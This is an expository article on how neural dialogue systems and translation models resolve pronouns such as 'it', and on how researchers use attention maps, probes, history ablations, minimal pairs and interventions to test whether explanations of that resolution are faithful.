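# Interpreting neural dialogue systems: how they resolve pronouns internally, why this is hard to inspect, and what symbolic components add

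## What a pronoun demands of a dialogue system, and what would explain its reply

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in speech or text, for instance to answer questions or book a table. After naming a restaurant, users tend to refer to it as "it", and the program has to match the pronoun to the restaurant. Earlier systems did this in a separate step that left a written result. Most current systems run on neural networks, where any matching takes place in long lists of numbers that no one can read directly.

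Suppose a user asks a dialogue system whether the restaurant Rosso has a table tonight. The system replies that Rosso has one at eight and another restaurant, Lena, has one at seven. The user types "Book it for four", meaning four people, and the system books Lena. Why did it choose Lena over Rosso?

The user asked about Rosso and never mentioned Lena, so "it" quite possibly meant Rosso, although Lena was the last restaurant to come up. The system may have matched "it" to Lena. It may instead have matched "it" to Rosso, found no table there for a party of four, and booked the alternative without reporting this. Or it may not have matched "it" to anything, because a network trained on thousands of booking conversations may have learned to book whichever restaurant came up last, whether or not the request contained a pronoun. These explanations all lead to the same booking but call for different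 repairs. For example, retraining the network on pronouns would not help if the system booked Lena because Rosso was full.

### Words that lean on earlier words

Anaphora is the use of an expression whose meaning depends on something mentioned earlier, such as "it" in "Book it for four". The earlier expression is the antecedent, here the word "Lena" or "Rosso" in the system's reply. The referent is the restaurant itself, or its row in the booking database. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), places a "discourse model" between antecedent and referent. This is the listener's running store of the entities mentioned in the conversation. A name adds an entity to the store, and a pronoun refers back to it. A booking system must also connect that entity to the right database row. If the city has two restaurants called Lena, the system can identify the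 right antecedent and still book the wrong restaurant.

Coreference is the relation between two expressions that have the same referent. Neither has to be a pronoun, so the user's "Rosso" and the system's "Rosso" corefer. An anaphoric expression does not always corefer with the words it depends on. If the user asks "Is the other one cheaper?" after Lena is booked, "the other one" refers to Rosso, but understanding it requires the mention of Lena.

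Ellipsis means leaving out words that the listener can recover from the conversation, as the system's own reply does when it omits "is free" from "Lena at seven". *Toward Implicit Reference in Dialog* (Vanderlyn, Anthonio and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such omissions, gives the example of a user who asks who the Chancellor of Germany is, then "And what is the capital?", then only "And the population?". The last question leaves out both the country and the verb. Zero anaphora is a reference that no word expresses, as when the user types "Book for four, please". Japanese and Chinese speakers do this routinely. People who give instructions to machines in English also seem to do it often, although English is supposed to allow it only in exceptional cases, such as recipes ("Bake for 30 minutes"). For one English dataset of about 3,000 task-oriented dialogues, the survey lists 1,436 instances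 of zero anaphora and 445 of pronouns. A method of inspection that starts by finding the word "it" would therefore have no word to start from in the more common case.

A system can resolve "it" only if the word refers to something. According to Jurafsky and Martin, between a quarter and a half of uses of "it" don't refer back to anything, as in "Is it raining?" If the word does refer to something, several cues help narrow the candidates. "It" is singular, which excludes the two restaurants together, and the object of "book" should be something one can book, which excludes "tonight". Pronouns usually refer to something mentioned within the last sentence or two, but both restaurants were. Grammatical role is often a good cue because listeners prefer subjects, but both names are subjects. The remaining cues conflict, since Lena was mentioned more recently but Rosso has come up twice, which makes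 it more prominent.

Sometimes only knowledge of the world can determine what a pronoun refers to. The textbook's example is a city council that denied demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. The grammar is the same in both versions, but "they" refers to the council in the first and the demonstrators in the second. Similarly, if Rosso is a wine bar where no table seats more than two, "for four" is enough to point to Lena. Without such knowledge, a human clerk would probably ask which one was meant.

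### A pipeline that states its interpretation

In the older design, a dialogue system is a chain of modules. One module analyzes the user's words, a dialogue manager tracks the conversation and consults the database, and a generator writes the reply. The modules pass each other statements in a human-readable notation, such as book(restaurant = Lena, people = 4). Such a statement is an explicit reference record, which is a text, program or memory entry that identifies the referent the system chose. The idea goes back at least to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program of about 1970 for conversing about toy blocks.

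The component that fills in "Lena" may itself be statistical. In the "mention-ranking" design that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the program numbers the expressions that could refer to something and gives each one a variable for its antecedent. For the expression numbered $i$ the variable is $y_i$, and its possible values are

$$y_i \in \{1, \dots, i-1, \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ stands for "no antecedent". The program scores every value and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, a function that maps any list of numbers to positive numbers that sum to one. Then it picks the most probable value.

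Leaving aside times and dates, the mentions are the user's "Rosso" (1), the system's "Rosso" (2), "Lena" (3) and "it" (4). If the four probabilities are 0.25, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.05, the program picks Lena. Rosso has a higher total, 0.55, but loses because that total is split between two mentions. This is a known weakness of resolvers that rank mentions without considering which entity each one refers to. Grouping the mentions by entity before ranking fixes it.

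The scores in a modern resolver come from a neural network, and why that network gave "Lena" 0.40 may be as obscure as anything inside a chat model. But the resolver records its choice, and if the booking module receives only that record, then Lena got the booking because of it.

### What happens to "it" inside an encoder-decoder

An encoder-decoder model is a neural network in which an encoder turns the input into vectors (lists of numbers) and a decoder generates the output from them word by word. In dialogue, the input is the conversation so far and the output is the reply. The model is usually a transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, with six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder.

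Software first splits the conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in a table. In the 2017 model, each vector has 512 entries. The software then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. At this stage the vector for "it" contains no information about restaurants and would be the same in any other conversation with "it" in the same position. In the standard design, which *TIDE* (2026) sets out to change, a word's identity enters the network only through this table. Each later layer works on the vectors produced by the layers before it.

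What they do is mix them. In each layer, the network computes three further vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at "it" with the key at every position by taking their dot product, that is, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. A softmax turns the results into attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that say how much one position draws on another. The output at "it" is the average of all the values under those weights. For all positions at once,

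$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Because the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, this is self-attention. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax toward all-or-nothing weights, from which, Vaswani and colleagues suspect, a network learns badly.

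A toy case with three candidate words, keys of four entries and values of two shows the arithmetic for the query at "it":

| Word | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosso | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
| Lena | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| seven | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | (0.5, 0.5) |

Each weight is one exponential divided by the sum of all three, 30.19. Without the division by 2, Lena's weight would be 0.87. The position of "it" receives the weighted average of the values, about (0.29, 0.71).

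The network's weight of 0.67 on Lena sets how much Lena contributes to the output, which also contains some Rosso and some "seven". The resolver's 0.40 also comes out of a softmax, but it is used to rank candidates, one of which is chosen while the others are discarded. The 0.67 is therefore not a measure of the network's confidence in choosing Lena. The weights also can't be recovered from the output, since weights of 0.29 on Rosso, 0.71 on Lena and 0 on "seven" would have produced the same pair of numbers. Most importantly, the resolver learns from texts in which annotators have marked the correct antecedents, whereas a chat model learns only to predict the words of replies, so no step of its training ties any particular weight to an antecedent.

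Each layer of the 2017 model runs eight such calculations in parallel, called attention "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values. The encoder alone has six layers, so it produces 48 sets of weights for the word "it". After the heads, each layer passes the vector at every position through a small network. In both steps, the layer adds the input vector to the output vector.

Researchers have measured how mixed the vectors become, mostly in BERT, which has an encoder but no decoder. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that after the first layer, a token's own input accounts for a median of only 30.6% of the vector at its position. It is still the largest single contributor at every position through the first three layers, but by the last two, another token contributes more at 30% of positions. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked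 Language Models* (2021) took into account the step that adds the old vector back and found less mixing than earlier work had supposed. Both papers agree that one can usually still tell which word a vector started as. The vector at the position of "it" therefore probably remains recognizable as "it", with traces of "Rosso", "Lena", "free" and "seven" in proportions that vary from layer to layer. But the encoder has no variable whose value must be either Rosso or Lena.

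The decoder now writes the reply. Each of its layers attends to the words written so far and, in a separate step, to the encoder's output, using queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder. A final calculation assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, the software emits one, and the process repeats with that token added. Suppose the reply has reached "I have booked" and "Lena" gets the highest probability. The choice first becomes visible here, but the output shows only the name, without the reason for it. Because every position in the decoder can attend to every position in the input, the decoder may have drawn on the vector at "it", into which the encoder had mixed information about Lena, or it may have drawn directly on the vector at "Lena" and hardly used the pronoun. However the choice was made, this is implicit resolution, which happens inside the vectors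 and produces no separate output stating the choice.

### One stack instead of two

Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning a single stack of layers processes the conversation and generates the reply. The attention formula is the same, except that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. An encoder can use the later words "for four" when computing the vector at "it", but in a decoder-only model that vector depends only on "it" and the words before it. If the size of the party decides between Rosso and Lena, the decision therefore has to form at a later position, and someone who inspects only the vector at "it" will miss it.

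Encoder-decoders are still in use, but they are now a minority. Of the models that *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compared on turning database facts into sentences, only T5 and T5Gemma 2 are encoder-decoders. The other open models are decoder-only, and OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-5. In *T5Gemma*, the Google engineers Zhang, Suganthan and Hora (2025) acknowledge that attention has shifted to decoder-only models, but say that encoder-decoders remain popular for summarization, translation and question answering, partly because they run efficiently. Their T5Gemma models start from the weights of a trained decoder-only model, which they adapt into an encoder and a decoder through further training. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech synthesis system built on T5Gemma.

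*T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to T5Gemma that does well on long inputs, which a dialogue system needs when an antecedent lies many turns back. Before any fine-tuning, its largest version averaged 57.1 on four long-input tests, against 50.7 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model from which it derives. Part of that lead may come from size, since the encoder and decoder together have about 7 billion parameters. The model also merges the decoder's two attention steps into one, with a single softmax over the reply so far and the encoded conversation. More weight on words the decoder has just written therefore leaves less for "Lena" in the conversation, and an analyst can no longer examine attention to the conversation separately. Google's *T5Gemma 2* announcement recommends the models for on-device use and leaves developers to train them for a particular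 task before deployment.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an experimental Google model that appeared in August 2026 and does not write from left to right. The model is an encoder-decoder whose two halves share their weights. Its decoder starts from a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together, in about twelve passes on average. The name of the restaurant could in principle be "Rosso" in one pass and "Lena" in a later one, so there would be no single moment at which the word appears.

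Decoder-only models therefore handle most of today's conversations. Much of the research on how networks process pronouns internally used encoder-decoders, but the basic difficulty in both designs is that they have no variable for the antecedent.

### Three questions to put to a system

An explanation of the booking is faithful if it describes what produced the output and is more than a plausible story. "It booked Lena because Lena was the last restaurant mentioned" is plausible. To find out whether it is faithful, one has to ask of the system:

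1. Can a person read which referent it chose?
2. Does changing that choice change the reply?
3. Can information about the referent reach the reply by another path, a bypass?

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. A system might write "it = Lena" into a log and then generate its reply from the raw conversation. Anyone can read the log, but editing it to "it = Rosso" does not change the reply, which never depended on it. If the generator receives both the log and the conversation, editing the log may change some replies and not others, depending on which input has more influence. A person who tried only a few examples could easily conclude that the log determined the reply. In the strict pipeline, all three answers are good because a person can read the record, the booking changes with it, and no other path exists. This depends on how the modules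 are connected, not only on the record being in words.

Researchers have three main tools for a neural network without a record, and two of them, attention maps and probes, address how the network reads a pronoun. An attention map displays the weights, and researchers hope that the word with the largest weight is the antecedent. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, published one for an English-to-French model in which the weights at "it" shift between "animal" and "street" as the sentence changes. That map shows one of eight heads, in one layer. Researchers dispute whether such maps explain anything, and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that the weights are only one part of what a layer does. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property out of the network's vectors, such as whether the vector at "it" goes with Rosso or with Lena. A successful probe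 shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

In an intervention, the researcher alters an internal vector, or an explicit record if the system has one, and observes whether the output changes. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) gave decoder-only models the opening "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". They then replaced the output of single attention heads with what the same heads had produced for "Mary and her bike", and checked whether the word "them" became less likely.

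Bypasses are harder to rule out. Suppose a researcher overwrites the vector at "it" with one taken from a conversation that was clearly about Rosso, and the system still books Lena. The vector may never have carried the choice, or it may have carried it while the decoder also drew directly on the word "Lena", which was enough to keep the reply unchanged. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher has to control the other routes too. Dang and colleagues do a version of this with path patching, which alters one component while holding the later ones at their original values, so that only its direct effect on the output remains. Even the small model of 2017 has 48 sets of weights per word, so there are many routes to check.

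## Early neural chat models: does the reply depend on the conversation at all?

A researcher can intervene without access to the vectors inside a network by changing the conversation the system receives and seeing whether the reply changes. If the researcher deletes both "Rosso" and "Lena" and the system still gives the same reply to "Book it for four", that reply did not depend on matching "it" to either name.

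Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) tried this on small chat models of the time in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* They trained three encoder-decoders: a transformer and two recurrent networks, one with attention and one without. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads the conversation word by word, updating a vector after each word. The training dialogues came from four datasets: DailyDialog (everyday conversations), Persona Chat (small talk between people playing assigned characters), MutualFriends (two partners work out which friend they have in common) and bAbI (artificial restaurant bookings).

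The models were trained on intact conversations, and the researchers altered the history only at test time, in ten ways. Five changes affected whole turns. The researchers kept only the last turn, dropped the first or the last, or shuffled or reversed the order of the turns. The other five affected the words within every turn. The researchers dropped 30% of the words, all the verbs or all the nouns, or shuffled or reversed the words.

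### What a rise in perplexity measures

Comparing the replies themselves would have been awkward, since two differently worded replies can be equally good. Sankar and colleagues instead took the reply recorded in the dataset and measured how much probability the model assigned to it. The usual measure is perplexity, which *Jet-Long* (2026) defines as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a reply with words $y_1, \dots, y_m$ after a history $x$,

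$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every word of the reply a probability of 1/40 has a perplexity of 40, and one that gives every word a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1.

The recorded reply stays the same, so any change in perplexity must come from the damage to the history. If perplexity doesn't change, the model predicted the reply just as well without the missing information, so on average it wasn't using it. A rise is harder to interpret, because the model may have relied on what was missing, or the damaged text may have been too unlike its training data.

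These are the results for the transformer:

| Dataset | Perplexity, intact history | Rise: only last turn kept | Rise: nouns deleted | Rise: words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Chat | 40.78 | 1.90 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| DailyDialog | 28.73 | 3.28 | 2.60 | 0.15 |
| MutualFriends | 10.63 | 20.11 | 1.50 | 0.07 |
| bAbI | 1.07 | 4.06 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

Most antecedents are nouns or contain one, so removing the nouns should make a model that resolves pronouns perform worse. On Persona Chat, removing them barely affected the transformer, whose average probability per word (the inverse of perplexity) fell from 2.45% to 2.43%. Shuffling the words made even less difference, on all four datasets. A model that ignores word order can't distinguish "Rosso at eight and Lena at seven" from "Lena at eight and Rosso at seven", and it can't identify grammatical roles. The recurrent networks were more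 sensitive to order, especially the order of turns. On Persona Chat, reversing the turns raised perplexity by 13.11 points for the recurrent network without attention and by 1.41 for the transformer.

MutualFriends is the clearest exception. When the models received only the last turn, the transformer's perplexity nearly tripled, and the perplexity of the recurrent network with attention rose by 32 points. The task may explain this, because finding a shared friend requires keeping track of what the partner has already said.

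Sankar and colleagues conclude that the changes are tiny in most cases, but the transformer depended on the nouns in restaurant-booking conversations more than the table suggests. A rise of 0.37 would be small from a perplexity of 40, but here it started from 1.07, so the average probability per word fell from about 93% to 69%.

### Why a fluent reply proves little

One of the paper's examples takes place in a clothes shop. The customer wants to buy a silk coat, the assistant shows the way and mentions that everything is handmade, and the recurrent network with attention continues with "How much is it?" That looks like a competent use of "it" for the coat. But when the researchers shuffled the words of every turn into nonsense, the network produced the same question. "How much is it?" suits almost any conversation in a shop, so a network can learn to produce it there without connecting "it"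 to anything. (The shuffled turns still contained "silk" and "coat", so the example does not prove that the coat was irrelevant, only that the sentences around it were.)

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *What did you refer to?*, also warn that a model can give a proper reply by using superficial patterns, so they asked chat models about the references directly. For example, after the line "I hear about it every time she comes here", the model was asked "What do you hear about?" The correct answer was "A clean house". DialoGPT, the best model on the English dialogues, matched the expected answer exactly in 16.6% of cases and scored 37.1 on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words.

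A network may process "it" differently when answering a question about the pronoun than when replying to the message that contains it. The network could name Rosso when asked and still book Lena, so even a perfect score on such questions would not show that its replies use the right referent.

Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, used probes to examine the internal representations of similar models. One probe had to judge whether a sentence correctly resolved an ambiguous pronoun. Its accuracy was between 47.5% and 52.2% for every model, below the 56.3% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. This is only weak evidence that the models don't resolve pronouns internally, because for the models with attention, the probe received an average over the words of each utterance. Averaging could easily obscure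 information about the antecedent at the position of "it".

### Two layers, and an average over every word

Sankar and colleagues' 2019 transformer was very small, with two layers of two attention heads each, far fewer than the original design. They tried a model closer to the original, but it overfitted, learning the training dialogues too closely to do well on new ones. Their results are therefore weak evidence about networks with dozens of layers and much more training text.

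The other objection is that perplexity averages over every word of every reply, and few of those words depend on an antecedent. In "I have booked Lena for four", only "Lena" does. If deleting the nouns halved the probability of one word in 89 and left the rest unchanged, perplexity would rise by 0.32, from 40.78 to 41.10, as observed on Persona Chat. So the result is compatible with a model that uses nouns heavily in the few places where they matter. This explanation is less convincing for shuffling, where the rise of 0.01 allows for only one such word in about 2,800.

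Later work supports the worry about averages. *Giraffe* (2023), a study of models adapted to longer inputs, found that perplexity was less sensitive to a decline in the use of context than a task that required the model to extract information from a long text. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) classified the turns of real chats with language models and found that 36.4% of user messages were self-contained, meaning they didn't need the earlier conversation.

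### Current models use the history, including their own mistakes

Current models' replies do depend on the conversation. When Huang and colleagues deleted the whole preceding conversation, reply quality dropped substantially for all four models they tested, including GPT-5.2. But models may depend on the wrong part of the history. In one chat, a user who had received code for UMAP, a method of visualizing data, later wrote only "use t-SNE instead", naming an alternative method. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code that did not belong in the t-SNE code. It wrote correct code when its earlier reply was removed from the history.

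*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured how much worse models perform overall when they receive instructions over several turns instead of all at once. The study split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. For example, an arithmetic problem about a boy called Jay became a question about when he would be ready for a snowball fight, followed by pieces such as "He can make 20 snowballs per hour" and "2 melt every 15 minutes". The pieces are full of pronouns and omissions, so a model has to use earlier turns to work out that "He" is Jay and "2" means two snowballs.

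Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by 39% on average compared with the complete instruction. As a control, the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, and the models kept 95.1% of their original score. This shows that the loss came from spreading the information over turns rather than from splitting it up. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, two turns were enough to cause the loss. The researchers attribute much of it to models that answer before they have all the information and then rely on their own wrong answers. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from patients' real questions to doctors, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first turn, but without such a control, the drop may be due to harder follow-up questions.

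In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop in multi-turn performance to users' ambiguous wording, including pronouns. In their version of the test, GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, and having another model rewrite the conversation as one explicit request recovered part of the loss. Laban and Hayashi's control is evidence that wording isn't the whole explanation, because the same fragments did little harm when sent in a single message. But the effect of wording can depend on whether the request is split across turns. If the model has already given a wrong answer, it may take the user's next fragment as acceptance of that answer, which can't happen when everything arrives at once.

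Systems that search documents before replying have an additional problem, because a search for "that film" doesn't identify the film, however well the language model itself handles the expression. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, turned long questions into conversations whose later messages could contain expressions like "that person" or "that film". Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest.

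*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to Sankar and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and edited only the model's own earlier replies. In 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had lowered the score, they replaced one earlier reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged" and let the model continue. About 58% of these replacements left the final score unchanged, 32% raised it and 11% lowered it. Of the 157 conversations with a strictly right or wrong outcome, 76 contained at least one reply whose replacement turned failure into success. Some of these changes were due to chance, since only 43 of 60 selected effects came out the same way in three runs.

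How far back a reply was in the conversation barely predicted whether it mattered. In Qwen3-14B, the only model whose internals the researchers examined, the attention weight on a reply also did not distinguish replies whose replacement helped from those whose replacement made no difference.

None of this is inherent to the networks. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond in conversation as they did when given the complete request in a single message. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

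### Do tests of reference measure understanding?

The conversation tests mix pronoun resolution with arithmetic, programming and many other skills, so a low score does not show which of these failed. Coreference benchmarks try to isolate pronoun resolution. The best known, the Winograd Schema Challenge, consists of pairs like the two sentences about the city council and the demonstrators, where changing one word changes who "they" refers to. Each is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in a single respect, so a consistent difference in the output must come from that change.

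Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, examined what such benchmarks measure. On 273 Winograd sentences, which are meant to be hard cases, the language model Llama 3.1 70B chose the right antecedent 82% of the time, against 71% for Maverick, a specialized coreference system. On ordinary pronouns, Llama did worse than Maverick, scoring 88% against 94% on a collection of English exam texts and 84% against 90% on a collection of mixed genres. A high score on Winograd sentences therefore doesn't guarantee competence with everyday uses of "it".

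The benchmarks also define coreference differently. Some count two general mentions of "trees" as coreferring and others don't, so a model trained under one definition loses points under another even if it interprets the text correctly. Like Zhang and colleagues' questions, these tests are about the pronoun itself and don't check what it contributes to a reply.

### Swapping Rosso and Lena

A minimal pair for the booking system can use the reply itself. The researcher reverses the system's offer, so that Lena at seven comes first and Rosso at eight second. Everything else stays the same, including the user's opening question about Rosso and the request "Book it for four". The possible explanations of the original booking make different predictions:

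| Explanation | Original order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| The network matches "it" to the last restaurant mentioned | Lena | Rosso |
| The network books the last restaurant mentioned and ignores "it" | Lena | Rosso |
| The network matches "it" to Rosso, which has no table for four | Lena | Lena |
| The network matches "it" to Lena because of the party size | Lena | Lena |

If the booking moves to Rosso, the choice depends on the order, which rules out the last two explanations. If it stays with Lena, the first two are ruled out. The researcher can also compare the probabilities of "Lena" and "Rosso" at the point where the reply names the restaurant, which avoids averaging over words unrelated to the choice. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30 in the original order and 0.48 and 0.40 after the swap. The system books Lena both times, but the odds in Lena's favor fall from 2 to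 1.2, so the order still has an effect.

The researcher would need to test more than one pair, using other restaurants and hours, because a network may have learned to prefer a particular name or time. Further pairs can separate more of the explanations. If the third explanation is right, giving Rosso a table for four in the database should move the booking to Rosso. Replacing "it" with "the first one" should change the booking unless the network ignores the referring expression.

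If the booking follows the referring expression in all these tests, the reply depends on what the user's words refer to, but the tests do not show where in the network the reference was resolved. A decoder that uses the vector at "it" and one that reads directly from the name "Lena" would give the same answers to every pair.

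## A translation model whose attention points to the antecedent

It is easier to find where a network resolves a reference if the network is built so that the earlier sentence enters at only one place. *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution* (Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues, 2018) describes such a network for translating English into Russian. The model is not a dialogue system, but it is an encoder-decoder that has to use the previous sentence to translate "it", and it was trained on film subtitles, which are largely conversation.

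### Why Russian needs the antecedent's gender

Russian nouns are masculine, feminine or neuter, and a pronoun takes the gender of the noun it refers to. Suppose someone says about Rosso, "It was closed." If the speaker called Rosso a restaurant (*restoran*, masculine) in the previous sentence, the Russian is *On byl zakryt*. For a pizzeria (*pitstseriya*, feminine) it is *Ona byla zakryta*, and for a café (*kafe*, neuter) it is *Ono bylo zakryto*. All three words change because the verb and the adjective also agree with the noun. "It" can also become a plural pronoun, since some singular English nouns, such as "watch", are plural in Russian.

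A system that translates each sentence separately may have to choose a pronoun's gender without seeing the antecedent, and it tends to choose masculine, the most frequent gender. A wrong choice often makes several words wrong at once. Ordinary training rewards a network for predicting the words of a reference translation, so it favors using the antecedent even though nobody marks which noun that is.

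The Russian translation also partly shows which antecedent the network used. A feminine pronoun rules out masculine candidates, but if both candidates are masculine, the translation is the same whichever one the network used.

### A single channel for the previous sentence

Voita and colleagues started from the standard transformer, with six layers and eight heads per layer, and added a second encoder for the previous sentence. The two encoders share the parameters of their first five layers but process their sentences separately, so the vector at "it" contains nothing from the previous sentence until the sixth layer.

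In the sixth layer, the network makes two attention calculations for each word of the current sentence. One covers the current sentence and gives a vector $c_i^{\text{self}}$ for the word at position $i$. The other covers the output of the context encoder and gives $c_i^{\text{context}}$. A gate then mixes the two:

$$g_i=\sigma\!\left(W_g\,[c_i^{\text{self}},\,c_i^{\text{context}}]+b_g\right)$$

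$$c_i=g_i\odot c_i^{\text{self}}+(1-g_i)\odot c_i^{\text{context}}$$

The square brackets join the two vectors end to end, and training sets the numbers in $W_g$ and $b_g$. The function $\sigma$ turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If an entry of the gate is 0.7, the result takes 70% of that entry from the current sentence and 30% from the context, and if it is 1, the context contributes nothing to that entry.

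The decoder is standard. It uses the main encoder's output and the Russian words it has already generated for the current sentence, and it has no direct access to the previous sentence in either language. Any information from the previous sentence must therefore reach the translation through this one attention layer. Voita and colleagues chose this design partly because, in the usual alternative of joining the two sentences into one long input, contextual information could "bypass the attention layer and hence remain undetected".

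Information from the context must pass through this layer, but it can enter at words other than the pronoun. In "It was closed", the network can also draw on the context at "was" and "closed", so the gender could reach the verb without passing through the vector at "it". The attention weights also show only part of the calculation, because the gate can block information that receives a high weight.

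### The gain is largest where guessing fails

BLEU, the usual score for translations, measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one, on a scale up to 100. The model scored 30.14, against 29.46 for the same transformer without context. Joining the two sentences into one input gave 29.53, so the design that is easier to inspect also scored higher.

Two controls indicate that the gain comes from the content of the previous sentence. A model that received the next sentence instead scored 29.31, although the next sentence is about as informative on the topic. When the researchers gave the trained model a random sentence as context, its score fell to 29.69, which removed about two thirds of the gain. The second control matters because *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (Yin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) cites later work which found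 that random signals helped models with a separate context encoder about as much as real context did.

The gain was much larger for sentences in which "it" referred to a noun in the previous sentence, and it depended on the gender of the Russian pronoun:

| Reference translation of "it" | BLEU without context | BLEU with previous sentence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 26.9 | 27.2 | 0.3 |
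| Feminine | 21.8 | 26.6 | 4.8 |
| Neuter | 22.1 | 24.0 | 1.9 |
| Plural | 18.2 | 22.5 | 4.3 |

A model that obtains gender from the context should produce this pattern, with little improvement where the default guess was already right. BLEU is an imprecise measure of pronoun translation because it counts every word of the sentence. Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, instead test whether a model gives the correct translation a higher probability than a copy with the wrong pronoun. Even so, gains of 4.8 BLEU for one gender and 0.3 for another are hard to explain by anything other than gender.

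### Where the weight goes

Voita and colleagues averaged the weights of the attention to the context sentence over the heads. Most of the weight fell on the markers that open and close the sentence, and much less on its words. They hypothesize that the network attends to the markers when it doesn't need the context. Attention weights always add up to one, so they must fall somewhere even when a word can be translated without context, and the markers carry little information.

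The researchers therefore counted only the weight on real words, leaving out the markers and punctuation. The model put more of this weight on the context for "it" than for any other English word, with an average of 0.376. The remaining 62% or so went to markers and punctuation. "Yours" came second, and "yes" third. "Yes" is not a pronoun, but it tends to open short sentences, and the weights on context were higher at the beginning of a sentence and in short sentences. The gain in BLEU was not disproportionately large for short sentences, so their higher weights did not mean that the context was more useful for translating them.

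Next they checked whether the weight at "it" fell on the right word. They took 500 sentences in which CoreNLP, a software package that includes a coreference resolver, had linked "it" to a noun in the previous sentence, and asked people to mark the antecedent. People found a noun antecedent in that sentence in 79% of cases. In those cases, the word with the highest weight (again ignoring markers and punctuation) belonged to the antecedent 72% of the time. CoreNLP was right 77% of the time, and always picking the last noun would have been right 54% of the time.

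The network and the resolver often failed on different sentences:

| | CoreNLP right | CoreNLP wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attention right | 53% | 19% |
| Attention wrong | 24% | 4% |

Attention, CoreNLP or both were right in 96% of cases. Both failed in the other 4%, compared with about 6% expected if their errors were unrelated, so there is no sign that they share the same weaknesses. The comparison somewhat favors CoreNLP, because the sample contains only sentences in which it had found a noun antecedent. The sample also leaves out the easy cases with a single noun in the context, where any rule that picks a noun must succeed, while the highest attention weight sometimes lay on another kind of word.

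This is a strong result for a network trained without labeled antecedents. Still, a person who relies on the attention map to find the antecedent will be wrong in more than a quarter of such cases, and can't tell from the map which ones. In those cases, the network may have used the wrong noun, or it may have used the right one in a way that the averaged weights don't show.

### Does a high weight explain the output?

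One of the paper's attention maps shows a high weight between "it" and "heart". The map alone does not show that this weight caused the model to produce a neuter pronoun, and researchers began debating such causal claims the next year.

Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested networks with a recurrent encoder and one attention layer, mostly on text classification, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

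To test the first requirement, they deleted one word at a time, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared this ranking of the words with their ranking by attention weight. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged about 0.3 for film reviews and 0.14 or less for deciding whether a post was about hockey or baseball.

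To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. They either shuffled the weights or searched for ones that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the network had put a high weight on "waste", but weights that emphasized "was" gave the same score of 0.01. A reader would attribute that score to a different word depending on which weights they saw, and Jain and Wallace concluded that neither set can be trusted.

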